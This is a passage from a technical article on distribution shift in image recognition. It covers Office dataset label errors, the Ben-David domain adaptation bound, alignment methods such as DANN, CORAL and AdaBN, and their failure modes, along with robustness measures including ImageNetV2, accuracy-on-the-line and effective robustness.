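| Amazon → webcam | 58.1 | 75.1 | 76.8 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 48.6 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| SLR → Amazon | 47.9 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

Going from webcam photos to photos from a sharper SLR is the easiest of the six transfers in the Office dataset. Ash, Schapire and Engelhardt (2016) nevertheless used this example to introduce the problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Approximate Label Matching*, saying that a model trained on webcam photos will probably do badly on SLR photos.

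Transfers into Amazon are the hardest, partly because of faulty labels. Methods that adapt to unlabelled target pictures have almost closed the gap for transfers out of Amazon. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists 94% accuracy from Amazon to webcam for one well-known method, but only 71% from webcam to Amazon. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) had already pointed out that the backpack class contains two laptops and that some classes show the object in a single pose. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen later checked the Amazon pictures by hand and found 71 exact duplicates, an extended-warranty icon labelled "computer", and many pictures that show both a monitor and a keyboard although only one counts as correct. Some categories also differ in meaning between domains, which is concept shift and unrelated to the camera. Amazon's bike helmets include motorcycle helmets, while the SLR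 and webcam pictures show only bicycle helmets.

They replaced 834 of the 2,817 pictures, trying to keep the mix of images similar. Accuracy on Amazon pictures rose by 10 or 11 points, eliminating more than a quarter of ResNet-50's apparent errors there. When the Amazon pictures were used for training instead, accuracy changed by less than three points, up in one case and down in the other. A network can tolerate some wrong labels during training, but a wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer count as an error.

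### How much of the gap is due to the camera

Office supports the fairly narrow claim that replacing this SLR with this webcam lowers accuracy only a little when the objects stay the same and the network has already learned from a large collection of web photographs. The two transfers from Amazon allow a rough estimate of the loss. Their targets show the same objects, so most of the difference in accuracy between them should come from the cameras. That difference is about 4 points for CaffeNet and 7 for ResNet-50, or 2 after the cleaning.

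The full drop from Amazon to webcam is much larger. *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2013) measured it on 16 of the categories with features like those of Donahue and colleagues. A classifier trained on Amazon pictures was right on 80% of other Amazon pictures and 54% of webcam pictures, a loss of 26 points. The studies differ in categories and training data, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but they suggest that the webcam's poor image quality accounts for only a small part of the loss. Even with the SLR, which is a good camera, CaffeNet mislabels 38% of the pictures after training on Amazon.

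The rest presumably comes from the objects, the angles and the background, whose effects can't be cleanly separated in Office. *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) points to the background, which the SLR and webcam pictures have and the Amazon pictures mostly lack. To locate the shift inside the pictures, Tommasi and colleagues trained a network to tell two domains apart, covered one small patch of a picture at a time, and recorded how much the network's internal description changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, patches on the object mattered slightly more than patches around it, both for Amazon against SLR (0.48 to 0.43) and for SLR against webcam (0.44 to 0.41). For Amazon against webcam, they named the background as the main cause, but the average they printed for it (0.24) was lower than the one for the object (0.27). All these differences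 are small, and the features that distinguish two domains may not be the ones that make an object recognizer fail.

The good results between SLR and webcam also need careful interpretation. A model trained on webcam pictures of five staplers is tested on SLR pictures of the same five, so it may succeed by recognizing those individual objects. A model trained on Amazon pictures has to recognize staplers it has never seen. Results on Office therefore don't show how well a network would perform when the stapler and the camera are both new.

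*Domain Separation Networks* points out that pretraining a network on ImageNet in effect gives it another source domain. ImageNet's photographs come from many different cameras, and 16 of the 31 Office categories are also ImageNet categories. The gap between SLR and webcam may therefore be small because the network had already learned about noise and blur during pretraining. But training on web photographs alone did not close the larger gap. When Hoffman and colleagues trained their classifier on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures of the 16 shared categories, it scored 74.5% on ImageNet and 59% on the webcam images.

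Finally, Office is small, and its pictures have lost much of the difference between the cameras. The ruler category has only seven SLR pictures. An accuracy of 99.1% on the 498 SLR pictures means four or five errors, which leaves almost no room to measure an improvement. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen give the average picture size in Office as 418 by 418 pixels. At full resolution, the SLR pictures alone would push the average width above 500, so the copies in common use must already have been shrunk before any network shrinks them again.

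## Distance between domains, and adapting with unlabelled images

A developer can use unlabelled pictures to measure how different two domains look, but not to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper limit on a model's error in the target domain. The limit depends on the model's error in the source domain, a distance between the two sets of pictures, and a quantity λ that nobody can compute without target labels. Many adaptation methods reduce the source error and the distance, and their developers hope that λ is small.

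### An upper limit on target error

The theorem is about tasks with two classes, such as telling mugs from staplers. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer is willing to consider, for instance every possible setting of one network's parameters. Then for every f in H,

Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Rₛ(f) and Rₜ(f) are the error rates of f on the source and target domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of the source pictures and some fraction of the target pictures, and measuring these fractions requires no labels. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the two fractions over all pairs in H, so it lies between 0 and 2.

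The last term, λ, is the lowest value of Rₛ + Rₜ that a single classifier in H can reach. It is small if one classifier works well in both domains. If the task is to name colours and the new camera renders red mugs exactly as the old one rendered brown mugs, λ is large because no single classifier can label both correctly.

The proof is short. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest total error.

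1. If f mislabels a target picture, then either f* also mislabels it or the two disagree. So Rₜ(f) is at most Rₜ(f*) plus the rate at which f and f* disagree on target pictures.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source pictures.
3. When they disagree on a source picture, one of them is wrong. So they disagree on at most Rₛ(f) + Rₛ(f*) of the source pictures.

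Adding these up gives Rₛ(f) + ½ d + Rₛ(f*) + Rₜ(f*), and the last two terms sum to λ. With a source error of 5%, a distance of 0.4 and a λ of 4%, the target error can't exceed 29%. With a distance of 2, the limit is at least 100%, so every classifier meets it.

Unlike importance weighting, the theorem doesn't require P(y | x) to stay the same, because any conflict between the two labelling rules raises λ. It also doesn't require the two domains to overlap. A more obvious measure, the variation distance, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of pictures. It reaches its maximum of 2 if two cameras never produce the same picture, even if they differ only by a faint grain. Ben-David and colleagues rejected it as needlessly strict and, in general, impossible to estimate accurately from a finite sample. Their own distance ignores the grain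 if no classifier in H responds to it. A large network can respond to grain, so this advantage is smaller for deep learning.

Estimating d from samples adds another term to the limit, which shrinks with more unlabelled pictures and grows with the flexibility of H. Flexibility here means the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100, 10,000 pictures from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 1.8, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Deep networks usually have a far higher VC dimension, so the theorem rarely gives a useful number for a real network, although it shows what adaptation needs in order to work.

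### Measuring the distance by guessing the domain

Searching through all pairs of classifiers is impractical, so researchers usually estimate a simpler distance that needs only one classifier at a time. It is twice the largest difference in how often a classifier answers "yes" in the two domains. If a classifier answers "webcam" for 95% of webcam pictures and 5% of shop pictures, the difference is 0.9 and the distance is at least 1.8. The estimate, known as the proxy A-distance, therefore depends on how well a classifier can guess where a picture came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, computed it as follows:

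1. Pool the pictures from both domains, in equal numbers, and label each one with its domain instead of its object.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Train classifiers on one half to guess the domain.
4. Measure their error on the other half, and call the lowest error e.
5. The distance is 2(1 − 2e).

| Error e when guessing the domain | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 0 |
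| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 |

The result depends on the classifier and on how the images are represented. A linear classifier on raw pixels may miss a difference between domains that a deep network detects clearly, so a low value can mean only that the classifier was too weak. A high value is more conclusive. As long as H includes a classifier that gives every image the same label, the distance in the theorem is at least as large as the simpler distance. A true value of 1.8 then adds at least 0.9 to the upper bound on target error, so the bound places almost no constraint on that error.

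### Datasets that a network can tell apart

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify a picture's domain, in this case which of 12 well-known image collections it came from. They called the game "Name That Dataset", and the classifier did much better than chance. They took this as a sign that each collection had its own bias, and called on researchers to build more representative ones.

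Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, which consists of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. After training on a million pictures from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would give 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three "datasets". A network could memorize which of the three each training picture belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new pictures, as expected when the distributions are the same.

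It is less clear what the networks had noticed. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise, altered the colours or shrank them, and then trained and tested on the results. Accuracy was still 78.4% with pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% with 32 by 32. They concluded that the networks did not rely mainly on low-level traces such as those left by compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and shrinking pictures of different sizes to one common size leaves different traces. They trained three networks on the same three collections and then showed them 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures started at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks attributed 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. The networks attributed about half of the textures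 that started at 640 by 640 to CC, where that size is common.

In another test, they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again before training. This lowered one network's accuracy from 84% to 71%, which is still more than twice the chance level. But shrinking removes real detail as well as the traces of resizing. The textures are better evidence because they show that size alone can determine the answer, though not that it is the only clue. Participants in Liu and He's study named several others, such as DataComp's white backgrounds and YFCC's people and scenery.

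A trace of resizing may be harmless to a recognizer. Suppose one camera stamps a small logo in the corner of every picture. A classifier could use the logo to identify the domain perfectly, which gives the maximum distance of 2, but a model that ignores the corner would recognize mugs equally well with either camera. A difference between domains does harm only if it affects the features that the model uses to predict the label. The theorem doesn't separate harmful differences from harmless ones, because its limit applies to every classifier in H, including those that use the logo.

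In practice the distance has some predictive value. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy fell below 80% only in the four that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same crawl of the web. These two were also good substitutes for each other in training. Liu and He trained networks without labels to match differently altered copies of the same picture, then measured the loss on LAION (lower is better). The loss was 1.78 after training on LAION itself, 1.80 after training on DataComp and 2.76 after training on YFCC, though this isn't a test of object recognition.

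The distance between domains is an unreliable guide to accuracy on its own, as an experiment with product reviews shows. Ganin and colleagues tested text features that a separate method, mSDA, had learned from unlabelled reviews of books, films, electronics and kitchen appliances. These features helped classifiers trained on one kind of product work on another, but the distance between the domains was larger than with the original word counts. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory, but the theory only sets an upper limit on the error, and that limit can rise while the error falls.

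### Three ways to bring the domains together

A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses a label. The theorem suggests training the network so that these features have the same distribution for shop and webcam pictures. No classifier using them could then tell the domains apart, so the distance between the domains would be zero. A low error on the labelled shop photographs would then imply a low error on the webcam pictures, provided that λ is small. Three well-known methods try to match the distributions in different ways.

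| Method | What it tries to make equal | What it has to train |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | The whole distribution of the features | The network, together with a domain classifier |
| Correlation alignment (CORAL) | How the features vary together | Only the final classifier, in the basic version |
| Adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) | The mean and spread of each feature | Nothing |

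DANN, the method of Ganin and colleagues, builds the proxy distance into training. Its network has a feature extractor whose output feeds both a label predictor and a domain classifier.

1. Each batch of training pictures is half source and half target.
2. The label predictor guesses the object. Only the source pictures count towards its loss, since the others have no labels.
3. The domain classifier guesses the domain of every picture.
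4. Training adjusts both of these parts to lower their own losses.
5. Training adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss, so that the features remain useful for naming objects but reveal less about the domain.

For the extractor's parameters θ, the update is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − κ ∂L_domain/∂θ),

where μ is the size of the step and κ is the weight on confusing the domain classifier. The minus sign in front of κ is the only departure from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a "gradient reversal layer", which passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections that come back from the domain classifier. They raise κ gradually from 0 to 1, because the domain classifier's early guesses are mostly noise. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

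In one test, Ganin and colleagues trained a network on about 500,000 computer-generated house numbers and used it on real ones from street photographs. The method closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on the generated numbers and one trained on labelled real ones. But for product reviews in their original form, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 percentage points over the twelve transfers between kinds of product, even though the distance between the domains fell.

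A developer also has to choose κ and decide when to stop training, without any target labels to check the result. For the reviews, Ganin and colleagues tested a trained model indirectly. They used it to label the target data, trained a second model on those guessed labels, and measured the second model's accuracy on labelled source data. Good accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that the guessed labels were right.

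In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) proposed **CORAL**, a method that takes four lines of code. It uses covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Let Cₛ and Cₜ be the covariance matrices of the source and target features, each with a small constant added to the diagonal for numerical stability.

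1. Subtract the mean of each feature, separately for each domain.
2. Multiply the source features by Cₛ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it leaves the features uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Multiply the result by Cₜ^(1/2), which gives the source features the target's pattern of variation.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the transformed source features and their labels, and use it on the target features.

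With a single feature, this means dividing by the source's standard deviation and multiplying by the target's. Sun and colleagues argue that whitening both domains fails because the source and target features tend to vary along different directions. Transforming the Office features took less than a minute on a laptop. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) points out that the method matches only second-order statistics, so two domains can have the same variances and correlations but differently shaped distributions. For example, the features might form two clusters in one domain and a single cloud in the other. The same work describes Deep CORAL, which penalises the difference between covariances while the network trains.

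**AdaBN.** Many networks already standardize their features between layers, a step known as batch normalization. As *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) explains, each feature x becomes

y = γ (x − m) / s + β,

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. In ordinary use, m and s come from the training pictures. Adaptive batch normalization recomputes them from unlabelled target pictures and leaves everything else alone. The method rests on the assumption, described in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), that the network's weights hold what it knows about the task while m and s hold what is specific to the domain. A related method, AutoDIAL, mixes the statistics of both domains, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023).

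This works perfectly in one simple case. Suppose a new camera changes a feature from x to ax + b for every picture, with a above zero, as a change in contrast and brightness might do. The new mean is am + b and the new standard deviation is as, so

(ax + b − am − b) / (as) = (x − m) / s,

and the later layers receive exactly what they received before. The calculation assumes that the new camera photographs the same mix of objects. If it sees mostly mugs, m moves towards the value typical of mugs, and the correction removes part of the difference between mugs and other things.

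Sun and colleagues compared CORAL and DANN on Office. All the results below are percentages of correct labels, obtained with AlexNet, an early deep network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Trained on → used on | No adaptation | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 53.0 | 61.9 | 67.3 |
| SLR → webcam | 94.8 | 96.2 | 94.0 |
| Webcam → SLR | 99.1 | 99.5 | 93.7 |

Both methods helped when the objects, backgrounds and camera all changed. When mainly the camera changed, there was little room for improvement. CORAL added about a point, and DANN scored below the unadapted network. The DANN figures come from an earlier publication whose networks were trained differently, so the alignment itself may not have caused the drop.

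### Where the argument for alignment can fail

The case for these methods has three premises: training makes the features indistinguishable, the source error stays low, and λ is small. A developer can check the source error directly. The domain classifier gives only a partial check on the features, because a stronger classifier might still find a difference. Checking λ would require target labels, which the developer lacks.

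Researchers have often assumed that λ is small. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, introduces the theorem by saying that this term is expected to be negligible and "can be disregarded". That may be reasonable for the original pictures, because a person can recognize a mug in either domain, so a good common rule must exist. But once a network has turned pictures into features, the relevant λ is the error of the best classifier that uses those features, and alignment can change λ by changing the features. In an extreme case, if the extractor gave every picture the same features, the domains would match perfectly but no classifier could tell one object from another.

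The source error would expose that failure, since it would be high too. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which the source error gives no warning. A small version needs only one feature and two cameras, each of which photographs equal numbers of mugs and staplers:

| | First camera (labelled) | Second camera (unlabelled) |
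|---|---|---|
| Staplers | 1 | 6 |
| Mugs | 2 | 5 |

The rule "mug if the feature is between 2 and 5" classifies every picture correctly, so λ is 0. Suppose we then align the domains by subtracting each camera's mean, which is 1.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second. Both cameras now give −0.5 for half of their pictures and 0.5 for the other half, so the two distributions are identical. But 0.5 means a mug for the first camera and a stapler for the second. Any rule that is right about every picture from the first camera is therefore wrong about every picture from the second, and λ rises to 1. Without alignment, a model that learned "mug if above 1.5" from the first camera would have called everything from the second a mug and been right half the time.

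Flipping the second camera's values after subtracting the mean would have matched the distributions just as well and made every label correct. Unlabelled pictures can't show which alignment is right. The example is artificial, and a real network has thousands of features that are unlikely to all reverse at once. A partial failure is more plausible, such as matching the target's laptops with the source's monitors.

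Aligning features can also cause errors when the class proportions differ between domains. Suppose that half of the shop's pictures show mugs but 80% of the webcam's do, and that the two cameras are otherwise identical. A model trained on the shop's pictures might then classify every webcam picture correctly without adaptation. If the features are perfectly aligned, however, the model must label the same share p of pictures as mugs in both domains. The source error is at least the difference between p and 0.5, and the target error is at least the difference between p and 0.8, so together they come to at least 30%. If the model makes no errors on the source, p is 0.5 and it mislabels at least 30% of the webcam pictures.

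Zhao and colleagues proved a general form of this result:

Rₛ + Rₜ ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ. D_labels compares the class proportions in the two domains, and D_features compares the features. The result applies when D_labels is the larger of the two. Bringing the features closer then raises the minimum total error. The formula gives weak limits (about 4 percentage points for the mugs, against 30 from the direct argument), and Zhao and colleagues say that it may not be the tightest possible. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that combine aligned features with a low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. That seems too strong for small differences. If mugs made up 50% of one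 domain and 52% of the other, the direct argument would require only two points of error, and a better match between the cameras could easily outweigh that.

Experiments with digit images fit the theory. Zhao and colleagues used DANN to move between three collections with somewhat different class proportions. Accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* describes the decline as more pronounced when the class proportions differed more. A developer without target labels would see only the improving source accuracy and have no direct way of knowing when to stop.

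One remedy is to align each class separately, so that the source's mugs match the target's mugs however common mugs are in each domain. This requires knowing which target pictures show mugs. Koniusz, Tas and Porikli (2016), in *Domain Adaptation by Mixture of Alignments of Second- or Higher-Order Scatter Tensors*, use a few labelled target pictures per class, and match each class's means and covariances only partially, to keep what is specific to each domain. Other methods use the model's own predictions as labels. This can work if most of the predictions are right, but if the model misclassifies the target's laptops as monitors, training will align them with monitors and reinforce the error. Developers can also reweight the source to match the target's estimated class proportions, although a new camera can make that estimate wrong.

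These objections are weakest for a pure sensor shift. When someone replaces the camera on a fixed tripod, the class proportions stay the same and the change in the features may be close to a simple rescaling. The objections are stronger for a robot that moves to another building, where the objects change too. A developer can also reduce the risk by choosing the unlabelled pictures carefully, for example by photographing the same objects with both cameras.

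### Does alignment still help large pretrained models?

Alignment can help less when the features are better. Sun and colleagues found that, with the older local patterns and ten object categories, CORAL raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on SLR pictures from 56% to 86% on webcam pictures. With AlexNet's features and all 31 categories, the gain was 1.4 points, because the unadapted network was already right 94.8% of the time. The gain from Amazon to webcam shrank much less, from about 14 points to 9. Alignment therefore still helped when the objects and backgrounds changed as well as the camera, and later adaptation methods nearly closed the remaining gap in accuracy.

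DINOv2 is a more recent model, trained without labels on far more pictures, 142 million in all. Its features still contain information about a picture's source, even though its training rewarded it for giving similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested it on the three web collections. When they sorted the features into three clusters without using labels, the clusters matched the collections for only 47% of pictures, where chance would give 33%. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better at this, although their clusters matched the object classes of a standard benchmark more closely than the smaller version's did. So the features group pictures mainly by content. Yet a simple linear classifier trained on the same features named the right collection 67% of the time, and adjusting the last part of the network raised this to 86%.

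By the theorem's measure, these domains remain some distance apart even for a large pretrained model, but that doesn't establish that alignment would improve the model's accuracy. The remaining difference might be as harmless as a logo in the corner, and removing it could disturb features that already work. Saleknia and Sabokrou measured how well the collections could be separated, but not how well a recognizer trained on one would do on another. Settling this would require comparing the same pretrained model with and without alignment, on labelled pictures from a new camera, with the class proportions first held equal and then varied.

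## Measuring robustness by accuracy

A developer who has labelled pictures from a new camera can measure a model's accuracy on them directly, but judging the model's robustness from the result is harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost almost three times as much accuracy.

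The raw drop is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy, which is 5 points for the first model and 14 for the second. The relative drop divides this by in-distribution accuracy, which gives 6% and 16%. The first model does better on both measures, although the second would make fewer mistakes with the new camera. A model that guesses at random would get a perfect score on both measures, because its accuracy stays at chance level with either camera.

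### Worst groups and corrupted pictures

An average can hide a failure that affects only a few pictures. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, often one for each combination of class and setting, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of faces that models must classify as blond or not blond. Very few of the blond people are men, so models typically learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. If 20 of 1,000 test pictures show blond men, a model that gets only those 20 wrong is 98% accurate but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Some studies, including *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), report both average and worst-group accuracy.

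The measure depends on defining the right groups. If nobody records which phone took each picture, a failure on one phone stays hidden. Small groups also give noisy results. With 20 pictures and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points.

Corruption error measures performance on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich altered with software. It contains 75 corruptions involving noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, as Gupta and Passerone (2025) describe in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*. These are 15 types at five strengths each. For each type, the corruption error is

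CE = (the model's error rates, summed over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed in the same way).

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over the 15 types. If a model mislabels 40% of noisy pictures on average and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the model's corruption error for noise is 50%. This measure also rewards accuracy on clean pictures. Relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. If the clean error is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the model's relative corruption error for noise is (40 − 24) / (80 − 44), or about 44%.

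Either average can hide a weakness that matters for a particular camera, since a model that handles fog well and noise badly may get the same score as one that does the reverse. The software also alters finished image files, whereas noise and blur in a real camera arise before the camera processes the image.

### The ImageNetV2 experiment

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a test set can lower accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether years of competition on the same test pictures had produced models that suited only those pictures. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could:

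1. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, and kept to a similar range of upload dates.
2. They showed the candidates to paid online workers in grids of 48, mixed with some original ImageNet pictures. The workers selected every picture that showed a given class, and at least ten workers saw each grid.
3. They calculated each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
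4. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten candidates so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures.
5. They checked the result by hand and removed wrongly labelled pictures.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and an older method without a deep network from 35.1% to 24.1%. The older method looks more robust than AlexNet when measured by raw drop (11.0 points against 12.5), but less robust when measured by relative drop (31% against 22%).

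The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.11 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that prompted the experiment, that newer models had merely adapted to the old test pictures, because their gains should then have shrunk on new ones. The drop in accuracy is also far too large to be chance in a test set of 10,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of pictures must differ in some way, despite their efforts to match them.

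They also found that accuracy depends heavily on which pictures are chosen. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they used the ten most frequently selected candidates in each class, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

### How much of the drop comes from selection?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture, and the likely error depends on where the picture came from.

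Suppose that 90% of people would select a clear picture and 60% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of the pictures in the original ImageNet, which had already been filtered, are clear, compared with only 20% in the unfiltered Flickr pool. If eight of ten workers selected a picture, the probability that it is clear is about 86% if it comes from ImageNet, but only about 29% if it comes from Flickr. Matching ImageNet and Flickr pictures that each got eight votes therefore pairs mostly clear pictures with mostly doubtful ones that by chance got more votes than expected.

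Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the matching should have made them equal. A statistical correction for this difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5) and the slope from 1.13 to 1.01. The selection of pictures may therefore also explain the apparent advantage of newer models. A slope of about 1 is still no evidence that the models had adapted to the old test set.

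Another explanation is that the standard score accepts only one label even when several are valid, as with Office's pictures of a monitor and a keyboard. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and found drops of 6 to 14 points under the standard score. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the originals. But the two sets of extra labels came from different annotation projects, and an earlier study that checked 1,000 pictures from each set put the shares at 34% and 30%. If ImageNetV2's annotators were more willing to accept extra labels, part of the reduction in the drops is also an artefact.

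These corrections change the explanation for the extra errors but don't remove them. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that the new pictures are harder mainly for networks. That can be true even if workers select the new pictures less often, because glancing over a grid of 48 pictures is a different task from labelling one carefully. When someone collects a test set with a new camera, part of the drop in accuracy may likewise come from how people chose and labelled the pictures.

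### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied how common the straight-line pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, measured each one's accuracy on an in-distribution and a shifted test set, and plotted the two against each other. The points often fell close to a line, especially after a probit transformation. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 84% to 98% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 84%.

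Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that could produce such a line. Let Φ(z) be the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. The probit is its inverse, Φ⁻¹.

1. Each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t).
2. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).
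3. The probit of this accuracy is (s − m) / √(v + 1), which is a straight-line function of s.
4. This is true of both test sets, so the two transformed accuracies are also straight-line functions of each other.

If the shift makes every picture harder by the same amount, the line has a slope of 1 and lies below the diagonal. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that the same pictures are difficult for all classifiers, which may not be true.

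Some of Miller and colleagues' results appear below. R² measures how well a line fits the data, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

| Training data | What changes in the test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New pictures collected in the same way (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
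| Computer-generated objects | Lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera traps, for networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera traps, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent random noise in each pixel | 0.44 |

Where the fit was good, even old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings or more pictures from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how large the target error can be. This regularity goes further, because one accuracy predicts the other even when the two are far apart.

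### Effective robustness

The line supplies the comparison that a raw drop lacks. Taori and colleagues fit it to ordinary models, read off the shifted accuracy β that it predicts for a given in-distribution accuracy, and define

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy).

The formula for ImageNetV2 predicts that a model that scores 76.8% on the original test set will score 65% on the new one. If the model scores 70% instead, it has 5 points of effective robustness. A second model that scores 84% on the original set and 73% on the new one is more accurate on both, but it has no effective robustness because the formula predicts 73%.

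A change that makes a model worse can therefore increase its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with a technique minus the shifted accuracy without it. In their tests on neighbouring frames of the same video, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way had a relative robustness of −8.5 points. These networks kept more of their accuracy than expected because they had less to begin with. A useful technique should score above zero on both measures.

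Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They distinguished synthetic shifts, in which researchers alter existing pictures, from natural shifts, in which the test pictures are new and unaltered. Effective robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial examples. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them gave no substantial protection against natural shifts.

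Only training on much larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, the most robust of the accurate models gained about 2 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below the line. Gains reached 29 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A method that trains on heavily altered pictures gained 11 points there, so synthetic changes can help with some natural shifts.

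The measure works best when it is clear what "in-distribution" means, and pretraining makes this less clear. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet moved networks to a different line for camera traps but not for satellite pictures. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for new camera angles, which helps little with satellite pictures because they are always taken from above. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, can also lie above the line.

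### When the line is weak or slopes downward

For some shifts, in-distribution accuracy barely predicts accuracy after the shift, so there is hardly a trend line from which to measure robustness. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which the task is to find tumours, and its test images come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

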